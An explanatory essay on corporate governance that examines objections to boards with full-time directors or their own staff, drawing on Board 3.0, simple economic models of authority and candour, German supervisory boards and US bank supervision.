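# Objections to staffed professional boards: role confusion, lost collegiality, capture and cost

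## What a staffed professional board is

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its managers. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, sets executive pay, plans for succession, approves the largest decisions and monitors financial reporting. It does not run the business from day to day. At most large American companies, nearly all directors are independent, meaning they have no job at the company and no significant tie to its management, and nearly all of these independent directors serve part-time.

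A staffed professional board differs from this in one or both of two ways. Some of its directors work mainly as directors, or the board has its own employees (analysts, lawyers, technical experts), who report to it rather than to management. Reformers have proposed versions of this since the early 1970s. They argue that directors who meet every other month and learn about the company from its managers are badly placed to judge those managers. Critics reply that the board's staff would grow into a second management, that directors would no longer decide as equals, that the new directors would come to serve the managers they oversee or the investors who chose them (capture), and that the cost would exceed the return. These are causal claims, and different ones apply to different proposals.

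### The monitoring board

Reformers want to replace the monitoring board, in which mostly part-time independent directors supervise managers and rely on them for information. Gilson and Gordon (2019), two law professors who think this model is outdated, tell its history in *Board 3.0*. In the 1950s and 1960s, boards mostly gave advice. Their members were company officers, friends of the chief executive, and the company's own lawyers and bankers. In a shorter account of their proposal, Gilson and Gordon write that a director of that period who disagreed with management would resign rather than act.

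The Penn Central railroad, a blue-chip company, went bankrupt, and its board had not understood how much trouble the company was in. Other companies turned out to have paid bribes abroad and made illegal campaign contributions at home, and their directors had not thought it was their job to know. In 1976 the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg published the book that recast the board as a monitor of management. Two years later Harold Williams, chairman of the SEC, the American securities regulator, said that on his ideal board the chief executive would be the only manager and someone else would be chair. Chief executives had their own reason to accept independent directors. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, were more likely to uphold a defence against a hostile takeover if an independent board had approved it.

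Gilson and Gordon describe how the model works in practice. The board meets about every two months, and management shapes the agenda and selects the papers. Committees of directors handle audit, pay and nominations, relying on outside auditors and consultants. This gives the board a workable routine for compliance but much less help in judging whether the company's strategy is good, because no analyst works for the directors and only management can brief them in depth.

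So directors look at the share price, which is quite rational. They know that they have little information, that managers control what reaches them, and that securities analysts, whose views the price sums up, may have thought harder about the company than they have. But the price is a poor guide when the company has a good reason to keep part of its strategy secret, because investors cannot value a plan that nobody has announced. If an activist hedge fund buys a stake and attacks the strategy, the directors cannot say with any authority whether investors are short-sighted or the managers are deluded.

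Gilson and Gordon call such directors "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". "Boundedly motivated" refers to pay and career. About half of a director's pay commonly comes in stock, but the total is modest and rises little for excellent work. The typical director is also retired or close to it, with a reputation to lose and little to gain from a fight.

Their other argument is about scale. In 1976 J.P. Morgan had 9,662 employees, worked in 16 countries and had $1.8 billion in net revenue. In 2017 its successor, JPMorgan Chase, had 252,539 employees in 60 countries and $99.6 billion in net revenue. Over roughly the same period the board shrank from 24 directors to 11 or 12, because the prevailing view was that small boards monitor better. A bank that size is an extreme case, and mergers explain part of the growth, but it shows why asking directors to try harder has limits.

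### How much time directors have

*Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on workload, combining surveys by board advisory firms with its own review of companies' filings. Boards in the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, met 7.7 times on average in 2024, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, while average board size stayed at just under 11. To check whether extra work had moved into committees, the paper also counts every board and committee meeting at the 24 largest companies in the index. These averaged about 33 per company in 2005, 38 in 2015 and 35 in 2023. The totals cover all the committees together, so no single director attends close to 35 meetings.

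Meanwhile, boards have more to oversee. Regulators now expect directors to monitor cybersecurity, money-laundering controls and climate risk. Since 2019 Delaware judges have been willing to examine how boards spend their time, and in a case against Boeing the court noted that after the first 737 MAX crash the directors had spent more minutes on public relations than on safety. Boards must now also consider generative AI, and because the subject is unfamiliar, they tend to invite managers and outside experts to explain it, which takes up more meeting time. When Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee responsibility for environmental and social matters in 2018, the committee continued to meet four times a year.

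As a result, individual directors struggle to get through their board papers. Shapira and colleagues cite a practitioner study which found that the papers for a board meeting at a large company run to around 600 pages and that directors spend three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. The study comes from Board Intelligence, a company that sells services to boards and so has some interest in finding that their papers are too long, and the page figure is better treated as a rough indication. In the same firm's 2024 survey, 57% of directors had trouble picking out the key messages in their papers, and 42% thought managers were not frank enough about bad news.

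Meeting counts miss the telephone calls and dinners between meetings, which several directors told Shapira and colleagues had become more common. The researchers answer that directors make no decisions and keep no minutes on those calls, so anything they discuss still has to come back to a formal meeting.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a board is constrained more by the attention it can give to a question together than by the limits of any one director, which is awkward for reformers. Full-time directors with analysts could read all 600 pages and question the people who wrote them, but the board would have no more time for discussion unless it met more often or left more decisions to those who had done the reading. Shapira and colleagues would have regulators assign boards fewer tasks. They also observe that overloaded boards hand subjects to outside advisers, and that no one on the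 board owns the issue once the adviser's engagement ends. A permanent staff could help here, since it would still be there.

### Four versions of the remedy

**Arthur Goldberg's staff for outside directors.** Arthur Goldberg, President Kennedy's first Secretary of Labor, had a long career as a labour lawyer, jurist and ambassador (Shils 1997, *Arthur Goldberg*). In the early 1970s, after serving on the board of the airline TWA, he proposed that public companies give their outside directors a staff, while the directors stayed part-time. *Directors and the Federal Securities Laws* (Sommer 1974), an address by an SEC commissioner, records that the plan made headlines and that many people promptly rejected it, often with thoughtful arguments. Some companies took smaller steps. Texas Instruments created an "officer of the board", an outside director who worked about halfway between an active board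 member and an executive and monitored the company's officers on his colleagues' behalf. General Foods assigned an assistant secretary to obtain whatever information the directors wanted.

In 1991 Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman published *Reinventing the Outside Director*, an article addressed to the pension funds and other institutions that were coming to own most shares. As Gilson and Gordon summarise it, the scheme would make the directorship attractive enough that its holder wants to keep it, and make keeping it depend on the shareholders. Such a director has reason to do the job well and no reason to please the chief executive. The scheme stalled because it needs investors who are willing to choose directors. Gilson and Gordon report that institutions have kept asking publicly for better directors but remain reluctant to select any.

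Gilson and Gordon's proposal, Board 3.0, adds a few "empowered" directors to a conventional board. The conventional directors keep the compliance committees, while the new ones sit on a Strategy Review Committee, where they are supported by an internal office of analysts and can hire consultants. The new directors are mid-career professionals, paid mainly in long-term stock, who leave after a fixed term so that management has less time to win them over. The proposal is modeled on private equity firms, which buy companies outright and govern them through boards that rarely have more than six members, some of whom work for the firm and may meet weekly. The firm's senior staff and analysts can spend thousands of hours a year on one company.

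Board 3.0 is optional, and its inventors recommend it only where a company is complex or opaque enough to justify the expense. In an alternative version, a private equity firm would act as a relational investor, meaning one that holds a large stake for a long time and helps supply and support directors. The firm would buy a special class of shares with the right to elect directors for a set period, and would bring its own analysts.

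Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, also law professors, went furthest in their book *Outsourcing the Board* (2018). They would let shareholders elect a firm, called a board service provider, as the whole board. Stevelman and Haan (2019) explain the scheme and argue against it in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*. For each decision, the chief executive would speak to a contact person at the firm, who would consult its experts, and the firm would decide. The firm would charge the company an annual fee. State law would have to change first, because it requires directors to be natural persons. Stevelman and Haan like the prospect of directing as a full-time profession for which people train and compete. But they object that deliberation would move inside the provider, among employees who owe duties to the provider and none to the company. They also remark that only law professors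 were asking for the change.

### Four choices inside the proposals

These schemes differ so much that whether boards should have professional directors and staff is hardly one question. Each scheme separately specifies how many hours directors work, whether they have staff, who appoints them, and how they are paid.

Goldberg proposed changing only the staffing. Gilson and Kraakman proposed changing the director's job and whom the director answers to, and their plan does not depend on a staff. Board 3.0 changes hours, staff and pay. Its main version leaves appointment to the usual process, and the chief executive may even propose the scheme. Only the private equity version moves appointment to an investor. Board service providers change hours, staff, pay and appointment, although the change in appointment may be smaller than it looks. Shareholders would vote, but Gilson and Gordon expect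 management to drive the choice of provider, much as it drives the choice of auditor.

| Design choice | Objection it invites | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board has its own staff | Second management | Board 3.0, Goldberg's plan | Gilson and Kraakman's plan |
| Some directors work far longer hours than others | Lost collegiality | Board 3.0 | Goldberg's plan |
| Managers influence who is chosen | Capture by managers | Board service providers | Gilson and Kraakman's plan |
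| Investors choose | Capture by investors | Gilson and Kraakman's plan, Board 3.0 with a private equity investor | Goldberg's plan |
| Professional pay, plus a payroll | Cost exceeds return | Board 3.0 | Goldberg's plan at its smallest |

Cost comes closest to being an objection to every version of the staffed board, since even one assistant draws a salary. But the single assistant secretary at General Foods cost far less than a Board 3.0 strategy office with several highly paid directors would, so a cost argument that rules out the office may not rule out the assistant. Each of the other objections largely fails to apply to at least one version.

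The choices also affect one another. Gilson and Gordon note that people have long regarded high pay for directors as a threat to their independence, because managers have traditionally had a hand in selecting them. A well-paid director who needs the chief executive's goodwill to stay on has something to lose by asking hard questions. If shareholders control the renewal, the same salary makes the director anxious to please them, which removes capture by managers but invites capture by shareholders. A company could avoid both problems by leaving the directors' terms alone and hiring a few analysts for them, which is roughly what Goldberg wanted, but it would still face the objection about staff.

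## How board staff can turn into a second management

Critics of Arthur Goldberg's plan and of Board 3.0 expect the board's staff, and the directors they brief, to end up running the company alongside its executives. The critics call this a second management or a shadow management. It can happen without anyone intending it, even if everyone involved behaves sensibly.

Board staff can change a manager's decisions without giving any orders. For example, one of a board's three analysts might ask the head of a division for the costs of a new product, broken down by region. She only wants a spreadsheet, but the division head knows she works for the people who set the chief executive's pay and can dismiss him. The division head wonders why the board is worried about regional costs, and he postpones the launch in the most expensive region until he finds out.

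Next quarter the division head sends the board's analyst a draft of his plan, because an objection is easier to fix in a draft than to answer in the boardroom. She makes some reasonable comments and he adopts them. When the finished plan reaches the directors, the analyst they would ask for an independent opinion has already helped to write it. If the launch goes badly, the division head can truthfully say that she saw the plan and improved it.

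This can happen only if managers care what the board thinks, and they nearly always do. The later steps are less certain. The division head can clear his plan with the analyst only if she is willing to comment on it, and the board ends up reviewing its own work only if she also advises the directors on the finished version. A company could forbid her to do either. Very few public companies have given their boards enough staff to show whether such rules would hold, so most of the evidence has to come from banks, private equity firms, German companies and internal auditors.

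### Overseeing and managing as separate jobs

The objection assumes that overseeing a company and managing it are different jobs. American state statutes did not separate them, and made the board responsible for managing the business, or at least for directing its management. *The Independent Corporate Board* (Karmel, 1984) describes how this changed in the 1970s, when Karmel sat on the SEC. Melvin Eisenberg, whose 1976 book recast the board as a monitor, observed that the boards of large companies did neither, because running such a company takes far more time than outside directors have. At most they were in a position to supervise, and they generally did that badly too. He concluded that a board composed mainly of non-executives can rarely manage the business or make policy, and that it should choose the executives, supervise and advise them, and approve the largest projects.

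Critics of board staff can build on this, but Eisenberg's argument can also be used against them. It rests on directors' lack of time and knowledge, which full-time directors and analysts are supposed to remedy. He also wanted legal rules to ensure that the board received adequate and objective information, and a board staff is one way to provide it. He established that the board's job differs from management's, but left open whether a board can learn enough to do its own job well without drifting into management.

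The American Bar Association's *Corporate Director's Guidebook* of 1976 distinguished the two roles partly by time. Karmel reports that it classed anyone who gave substantially all of his attention to the company as a "management director", and that its model kept such people off the audit, pay and nominating committees. The definition was presumably meant for executives, but read literally it also covers a professional director who works full-time for one company and has never managed anything there. The test is crude, but it makes some sense, because a person who spends every working day on a company's affairs will probably start to help manage them.

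A second management is legal in the United States, because a board with the statutory power to direct the business is allowed to take over its strategy. The practical worry is that two groups may give the same employees conflicting signals, and that if the board has helped make a decision, nobody inside the company is left to judge it independently.

People with experience of both public and private boards notice boards drifting into management without necessarily minding it. At a 2021 conference on Board 3.0, printed in the *Private Equity* issue of the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance (2021), the investor Les Brun, who chaired two public companies and was lead director of the drug company Merck, sorted boards into collegial, collaborative and directive ones. Boards become directive when things go wrong, he said, and then, "particularly if they're significant owners, basically end up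 telling managements what to do". He added that directors of public companies seldom get the chance. Brun urged directors to demand more resources from their companies, and he did not mention staff when explaining why boards become directive.

Edward Rock, a law professor at New York University, came closer to the objection on the same panel. He placed strategy decisions with executives, described the American board as mainly a monitor, and said the Board 3.0 version appeared to take a more active part in setting strategy and explaining it to shareholders. He was describing a changed role, which doesn't prove harm. Still, it is hard to see how a committee of highly paid directors with its own strategy office could avoid forming views on what the strategy should be.

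Ordinary boards sometimes do management's work too. Sandra Wijnberg told the panel that she joined the board of Tyco International, an industrial conglomerate, in 2003 as part of an entirely new set of directors. Together with the company's leadership, they replaced about 200 of its top 300 managers, and over the years they twice split the company into three parts. She considers this a great success, and they did it without needing a standing strategy office. Critics who blame staff for board intrusion therefore have to show that staff make it routine, in good years as well as in emergencies.

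### What an informed board does to a manager's effort

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyze a related drawback in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board that knows nothing about the available projects has the right to choose among them, but it will approve whatever a trusted manager recommends, so the manager has real authority. If the board becomes better informed, some of that authority moves back to it, although nobody's rights have changed.

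In a simple version of their model, a board and a manager both look for a project worth doing. The board learns enough to choose with probability *E*. The manager learns enough with probability *e*, which also measures how hard he tries. An informed board picks the project it likes best. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite and the board agrees. If neither is informed, the company does nothing, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The manager privately gains *b* when his favourite goes ahead (a larger division, say, or more interesting work), and his effort lowers his payoff by *e*²/2.

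His effort matters only when the board is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. What he stands to gain by trying is therefore (1 − *E*)*eb* − *e*²/2, and this is largest when

*e* = (1 − *E*)*b*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *b* is 0.8. When *E* is 0.2, the manager's effort is 0.64. If the board hires analysts who raise *E* to 0.6, his effort falls by half, to 0.32, because the board will now probably make its own choice whatever he finds.

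The board is also looking for projects, so if he puts in less effort, that does not necessarily mean fewer are found. The third column below shows the chance that he or the board finds one, which is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*.

| Chance the board is informed (*E*) | Manager's effort (*e*) | Chance that someone finds a project | Value if the manager's favourite is worth 0.9 | Value if it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
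| 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.712 | 0.661 | 0.456 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.688 | 0.659 | 0.544 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.816 |

The chance of finding something falls from 0.80 to 0.688 as *E* rises from 0 to 0.4, recovers to 0.728 at 0.6, and returns to 0.80 only when *E* reaches 0.75. On these numbers, a moderately well-informed board is the worst kind, because it discourages the manager without knowing enough to make up for his lost effort. A company that starts with an ignorant board and hires a few analysts as a compromise could therefore end up worse off. The dip depends on *b*, the manager's private gain. If *b* is 0.5 or less, he was never trying very hard, and every improvement in the board's knowledge raises the chance.

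Counting projects in this way leaves out the main reason for having a board, that its choices may be better for shareholders than the manager's. Aghion and Tirole allow for this in the full model by letting the two disagree about which project is best. The last two columns of the table do the same, with the board's choice worth 1 to the company and the manager's favourite worth 0.9 or 0.5. They leave out the cost of informing the board. At 0.9, the company loses from a slightly better informed board and gains only once *E* passes about 0.61. At 0.5, more information helps at every step. If the manager's favourite is worth less than 0.625, the lost effort never outweighs the better choices.

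The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how well executives choose. Someone who expects them mostly to choose well will object that analysts discourage initiative, while someone who has watched chief executives build empires will gladly accept that loss. The model cannot show which view is right about a given company.

The model also leaves out that an executive whose pay follows the company's results has a reason to search even if the board may choose a different project. Scrutiny can also make people work harder by exposing those who do not, but in the simple version of the model it can only discourage them. The board and the manager search separately and at the same time, so the manager never sends the board a draft. The model therefore supports the claim that informed overseers reduce initiative, which is related to the second-management objection, but it does not address whether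 a board that helped shape a plan can still judge it fairly.

Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening ran a similar laboratory game in *The Lure of Authority* (2013). Participants with the right to decide often kept it when giving it away would have earned them more. They also put in more effort than would have earned them the most, while many subordinates put in less. If executives behave like those subordinates, the loss of effort is larger than the formula implies. But the subordinates were volunteers playing for small sums with no career to protect, and a division head is unlikely to stop trying because the board has hired an analyst.

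Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a superior with too many things to follow cannot interfere much, and that subordinates, knowing this, show more initiative. This bears on the overloaded boards Shapira and colleagues describe. A board's ignorance can serve as a promise to leave managers alone. That promise has a serious drawback, since it also protects the managers who most need interference, but a board that hires staff gives it up.

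### Bank boards and their supervisors

The Federal Reserve, which supervises American bank holding companies, found that it had itself blurred the roles of directors and managers. In 2017, after a review of board practice at large banks that took several years, it proposed new guidance because its expectations of boards and of senior managers had become hard to tell apart. It also found that boards were spending a good deal of time satisfying supervisors on matters outside their core responsibilities. Directors depended on senior managers for information, and the volume and complexity of their board papers could overwhelm them.

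Gilson and Gordon write that one of them attended a board retreat where the company's general counsel handed out a year's meeting agendas with the regulatory items blocked out. The agendas showed everyone how little time was left for strategy.

The final guidance, a letter known as SR 21-3, followed in February 2021 and applies to domestic holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It restricts the board to a few functions. Directors should set a clear strategy and the amount of risk the bank is willing to bear, and hold senior managers to account for carrying them out. They should support the independence of the risk managers and internal auditors, keep their own membership and committees fit for the work, and tell managers what information they want and in what form. The Federal Reserve had also proposed sending most of its examiners' findings to senior managers, and involving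 the board only if the problem lay with the board itself or if managers had failed to act.

This is indirect evidence about board staff, because bank examiners work for the government and can punish a bank, which gives their requests more force than an analyst's. Examiners did not run the banks, but they asked for assurances about one detail after another. Each request was reasonable by itself, and directors rearranged their work to provide the assurances. If board staff ask for assurances in the same way, managers could end up rearranging their work too.

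The Federal Reserve told boards to control their information more actively, not to know less, and that is easier when staff can request information for them. The evidence is weak in that the Federal Reserve was diagnosing its own conduct and published no measure of how far the roles had blurred. The new guidance also came with no test of whether it had separated them again.

### The German supervisory board

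German law separates oversight from management by requiring a stock corporation to have two boards, and nobody may normally sit on both. Shareholders elect the supervisory board, with employees electing up to half of it at larger companies. The supervisory board appoints the management board, which runs the company on its own responsibility, without taking instructions. Section 111 of the Stock Corporation Act forbids the company to transfer management to the supervisory board.

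But the same section requires either the company's articles or the supervisory board to name types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent, such as big acquisitions or loans. Such a list was optional until 2002. A German supervisory board can block these transactions, though it can order almost nothing. If it refuses consent, the managers may put the matter to the shareholders, who can override the refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast.

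A veto is a narrower power than a right to manage, but it also leads managers to consult the board early. A chief executive who needs consent for an acquisition will sound out the chair of the supervisory board long before the vote, and will drop or reshape a deal that looks likely to be refused. Anyone who answers to a body with a veto has the same incentive, including AI developers whose committee can halt a model's release. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats such early discussion as part of supervision. It held in 1991 that supervision covers future policy as well as past management, and that a supervisory board therefore carries it out by continually discussing future policy with the managers. So German law allows a board's analyst to see a draft plan, as long as the managers take the final decision and answer for it.

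German law makes it difficult for supervisory board members to rely on their own analysts. The board may demand a report from the managers at any time, inspect the books, and hire experts for particular tasks, but its members may not delegate their own work. In the 1982 case of the department-store company Hertie, the Federal Court of Justice rejected a member's claim to a general right to have his own adviser go through the auditor's report. Members must have or acquire the basic knowledge the job requires, and may seek help when a specific question goes beyond it.

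Large German companies have offices that serve the supervisory board, and lawyers there have argued over how far such an office may go. Few object to one that prepares meetings and keeps minutes, but collecting and analysing information is more contentious. The office's employees usually have contracts with the company, which the management board represents, so they may depend for promotion on the managers they help to supervise. Supporters of stronger offices reply that the duty to supervise implies the means to do it, including a budget and staff who answer to the chair. Opponents fear that the office would become a parallel administration with its own channels into the company, and that its analysis would gradually replace the members' personal judgement.

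The opponents have a point about personal judgement that American critics tend to overlook. Directors who lack time depend on whoever prepares their papers. Under Board 3.0 the new directors leave after a fixed term, while the analysts in the strategy office may stay for decades. A director in her first year would know far less than the head of that office, so real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, might pass from the managers to the staff and bypass the board. A company could rotate the analysts too, but it would lose the accumulated knowledge that made them useful.

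A German law passed in 2021, after the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, addresses a narrower version of this problem. At listed companies, banks and insurers, any member of the supervisory board's audit committee can get information directly from the heads of the central departments concerned with the committee's work, such as internal audit. The member has to ask through the committee's chair, who must pass the answer to the whole committee. The management board must be told of the inquiry without delay.

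This is clever drafting, though its effect remains to be seen. The department head doesn't have to guess what a director's private question means, because his superiors know about it and can tell him to carry on with his plans. It also keeps the director from building a personal network of informants. The drawback is that managers learn at once what the committee is looking into, which helps any who want to hide something from it.

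### Whether analysts can ask without steering

Defenders of board staff can reply that the analysts would only provide analysis, while executives would still run the company. Gilson and Gordon do not address the second-management objection directly, but their design implies this reply. Their strategy office gives directors "back-up support" in their dealings with management and has no authority of its own over anyone in the business. The company's by-laws and the committee's charter would set out the committee's powers, and shareholders could read both documents.

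If the reply means only that board staff may not give orders, it doesn't answer the objection. The analyst in the example never gave an order. Her question showed the division head where the board might overrule him, which it already had the right to do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the manager's effort falls purely because the board knows more. The same result could therefore occur in a company that gave its analysts no formal power.

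The reply is stronger as a rule about what the analysts work on. In the model, an informed board looks for its own projects and imposes them. Suppose instead that the staff only check the manager's proposals, that they check 60% of them, and that 90% of the proposals they check pass. His preferred project then goes ahead 94% of the time, and his effort falls from 0.80 to about 0.75, compared with 0.32 when a board that is informed 60% of the time makes the choice itself. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound, because a manager with good ideas has little to fear from staff who only look for bad ones. By this reasoning, Board 3.0, which wants directors to be able to tell management to take an activist's proposals seriously, runs a greater risk than a small office that tests the managers' figures.

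Internal audit suggests that staff can serve a board without becoming a second management. At most large American companies, internal auditors answer to the audit committee and can question nearly anyone, yet few people accuse them of running the business. One reason may be that the Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets their professional standards, presumes that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous year. A similar rule for board analysts would bar anyone who had commented on a draft plan from advising the directors on the final version. The board would need more than one analyst, and the rule would be harder to apply to strategy than to accounts and controls, because an analyst's opinion about one market affects their later advice about another.

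Takeovers are another case in which boards have their own experts without objection. Stephen Fraidin, a veteran takeover lawyer, told the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance panel that a board considering a merger was the best example of Board 3.0 in existence. Such a board hires bankers and lawyers, receives a great deal of information and questions managers closely. Fraidin has spent his career as one of those lawyers and may overstate how well this works. These advisers do not become a second management because they work on one transaction, which the board has to decide on anyway, and then leave. A permanent strategy office has no such limit, and its staff will want something to do in quiet years.

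Some reformers might accept that board staff can become a second management and defend the result. In the private equity firms that inspired Board 3.0, as Gilson and Gordon describe them, a partner known as an operator deals frequently with the chief executive and the chief executive's direct reports, gathers the board's information and sets its agenda. A board that dislikes the strategy can change it and fire the chief executive. This is a second management by any ordinary definition, and the firms that invented it have made a lot of money.

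It suits them because the private equity firm owns the company. If the operator's favourite idea fails, the firm bears most of the loss, and it does not rely on the company's board to judge whether its own partner was right. Shareholders of a public company do rely on the board for that. Board 3.0 would keep the conventional directors, who could in principle judge a strategy that the new directors had helped to shape, but they would know much less about it. Gilson and Gordon are concerned instead about friction when the new directors question the company's strategy or the managers' competence, though they think better decisions could more than make up for it. That friction may even be a good sign, because when board staff turn into a second management, managers settle everything with them beforehand and the meetings go smoothly.

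A board's right to information therefore always brings some influence, and would be of little use without it. Directors ask for regional costs because they might object to them. A company can control how early that influence arrives and who knows about it. It can send every request through the chair, tell the executives about each one, keep written records, and forbid analysts to comment on drafts.

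The last of these rules is the most effective but has the most serious drawback. An analyst who comments only on the final version will sometimes spot a serious mistake in April, and the company will keep spending money on it until the board meets in June.

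## What full-time directors do to candour and collegial decisions

A board's analysts can find only what people have written down or are willing to tell them. The board learns much of what it knows beyond that from the chief executive, who decides how much to say and when. Critics of staffed boards expect him to say less to directors who have the time and staff to use the information against him.

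Critics also worry that full-time directors will damage relations within the board, whose members are supposed to decide as equals, on shared information, and to trust each other enough to speak freely. If three directors work full-time and eight do not, the eight may defer to the three or resent them. This worry and the worry that the chief executive will stop speaking openly to the board are both often called lost collegiality, but they have different causes. A chief executive could go silent in front of a united board or keep talking to a divided one.

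### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that uses the same information to advise the chief executive and to monitor him. He likes the advice but dislikes the monitoring, because in the model it means taking a decision out of his hands. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it depends mainly on him for information.

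In the model, a company has to choose one project. The chief executive's favourite differs somewhat from the best project for shareholders, and he also values being in charge. He learns which group of projects is worth investigating. With probability *c* only he knows this, and he decides whether to tell the board. Otherwise the board knows it too. A board that knows which group to investigate discovers the best project for shareholders, while a board that doesn't know learns nothing useful. The board then tries to take control of the choice, and more independent directors try harder. If they succeed, they impose the project they think best. If they fail, the chief executive chooses after hearing their advice.

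He has good reason to value it. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote that overruling a chief executive by a formal vote amounts to firing him. Bower said that Coca-Cola's board had overruled Douglas Daft and that Daft stayed on with much less power.

As a simplified example, suppose the board's advice is worth 2 to him and keeping control is worth 10. If telling the directors what he knows raises the chance that they take over the decision by 0.1, he expects to gain 2 and lose 1, so he tells them. If it raises the chance by 0.3, he expects to lose 3, so he keeps quiet. The break-even point is 0.2. The example leaves out a smaller benefit of telling them, which is that he would rather the directors were well informed if they are going to take the decision anyway.

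In the full model the added chance equals *I* × *σ*². *I* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independent the directors are, and *σ*² measures how uncertain the chief executive remains about the best project after hearing their advice. He tells the board everything if its independence is just below the critical level and nothing if it is just above, so shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board, meaning one that finds it harder to overrule him.

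Some uncertainty remains because the directors slant their advice. They know he leans away from the shareholders' choice, so they exaggerate a little to pull him back, and he knows it. Suppose projects lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and his favourite is always 0.05 away from the best one. Under the paper's formula, the directors can then send at most three distinct messages, roughly low, middle and high. Even these remove about 80% of his uncertainty, so he loses a lot by keeping quiet.

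With these numbers, a fully independent board takes the decision away from an open chief executive less than 2% of the time, and he stays silent only if he values control at about 50 times what he expects to lose by choosing blind. Both figures depend on how Adams and Ferreira scale the cost of overruling him. If overruling him became ten times easier, which is one way to represent giving directors a staff, the board would do it about 18% of the time, and he would go silent once control was worth about five times that loss. The paper doesn't estimate what control is worth to a real chief executive. It explains how silence can come about and what makes it more likely, but not how common it is, and Adams and Ferreira accept that measuring how much managers share with their boards would be difficult.

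### What a second source of information changes

Reformers reply that staff would free the board from relying on the chief executive's goodwill. In the model this means a lower *c*, because the analysts sometimes find out for themselves. Adams and Ferreira would probably welcome this. They expect rules like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, to narrow the gap in knowledge and so make friendly boards less useful. They add that making directors more independent will not improve governance much without better access to information. Critics who use the model against staffed boards have to accept this part of it too.

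The value of *c* also has no effect on whether he talks. When he alone knows something, he weighs the same advice against the same risk of losing control, however often the analysts find things out on other occasions. Analysts who only gather information therefore don't silence him. They do silence him if they also make the directors readier to overrule him, which seems likely, since a good memo makes a director more confident.

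Whether the board then ends up knowing more depends on whether he was sharing what he knew before. Suppose the directors would discover 20% of what he knows on their own and 60% with a staff.

| Chief executive before the board hires staff | Chief executive afterwards | Share the board knows before | Share the board knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Still talks | 100% | 100% |
| Talks | Goes silent | 100% | 60% |
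| Silent | Still silent | 20% | 60% |
| Silent | Starts to talk | 20% | 100% |

Critics and reformers could both be right about different companies. Critics have in mind a chief executive who was open with a trusted board and stopped talking once it had a staff. The staff's work then replaces his disclosure, and the board loses 40 points. Reformers usually have in mind a chief executive who never said much and was already hiding things. There the staff adds to what the board knows, and the board gains 40 points.

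The analysis suggests that staff are most useful to directors whom executives already tell little. Adams and Ferreira apply their model to two-tier boards like the German one. In the model, the chief executive tells the management board everything, because it only advises him, and tells the supervisory board nothing unless he cares little about control. Adams and Ferreira quote an account that describes the flow of information to supervisors in German companies as sparse, and argue that this can suit shareholders. Giving such supervisors a staff could hardly make executives less candid with them. Adams and Ferreira treat the audit committee as a small supervisory board inside an American board, and the same reasoning applies to it.

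Board 3.0 gives the staff a more delicate role, because Gilson and Gordon's new directors would monitor strategy, the subject a chief executive most wants to discuss. A chief executive who wanted to think aloud about an acquisition would have to do so in front of the directors best equipped to stop it. The company could give him separate advisers with no say over his job, but the directors would then not hear what he told the advisers. In the model, separating the two roles is worth this loss only when he values control very highly.

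A chief executive who hides something also risks being found out. Adams and Ferreira mention in a footnote that a board could punish concealment, but set this aside because directors who spend little time at a company may not know what information they need. Full-time directors with analysts would know much better what they need, so this assumption is weakest for the boards that reformers propose.

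The earlier example can show how much this matters. Take the chief executive who keeps quiet because telling would cost him 3 and gain him 2, a net loss of 1. Let *s* be the chance that the staff would discover the fact anyway. Telling makes a difference to him only if they would not, so his expected loss from telling is 1 − *s*. If they discover it and he has hidden it, he pays a penalty *k*. He therefore tells when *sk* is at least 1 − *s*, or

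*k* ≥ (1 − *s*)/*s*.

If the staff would discover 60% of such facts, a penalty of 0.67 is enough, far less than the 10 he loses when the board overrules him. At 20% the penalty has to be 4. At 5% it has to be 19, nearly twice what he loses when overruled, and a penalty that large probably means losing his job. Boards sometimes go that far. OpenAI's board gave a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing its chief executive in 2023.

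This reply is persuasive for facts that leave a trace, such as a cost overrun, a failed test or a lost customer. It is much weaker for a chief executive's doubts about his deputy or his half-formed ideas, because nobody can prove that he had them. These are often what he most needs advice on. A staffed board will probably collect more hard facts but may hear fewer of the chief executive's doubts.

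Several speakers at the 2021 conference on Board 3.0, printed in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance, valued informal information. Gilson compared three ways a chief executive can reach the board. He can call every director, which takes up his day. He can write a memo, but it goes through the general counsel's office and comes out "radically more constrained and less current". Or he can call the lead director, the independent director who speaks for the others, and rely on that person to inform the rest. Gilson prefers this last channel, a telephone call between two people who trust each other, but it might work less well if the lead director had analysts taking notes.

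Yvonne Hao, a private equity investor who has been a chief executive, finance chief and operating chief, said that executives want a board that both supports and challenges them. Gabrielle Sulzberger, a director of Mastercard and Eli Lilly, disputed the claim that public directors are badly informed. She said that activist investors arrive with their own reports, but directors have a different kind of information, which comes partly from a trusted relationship with senior managers. She was defending her own job, which makes her account slightly less reliable, but it fits the model, in which chief executives tell the board most when they don't fear it.

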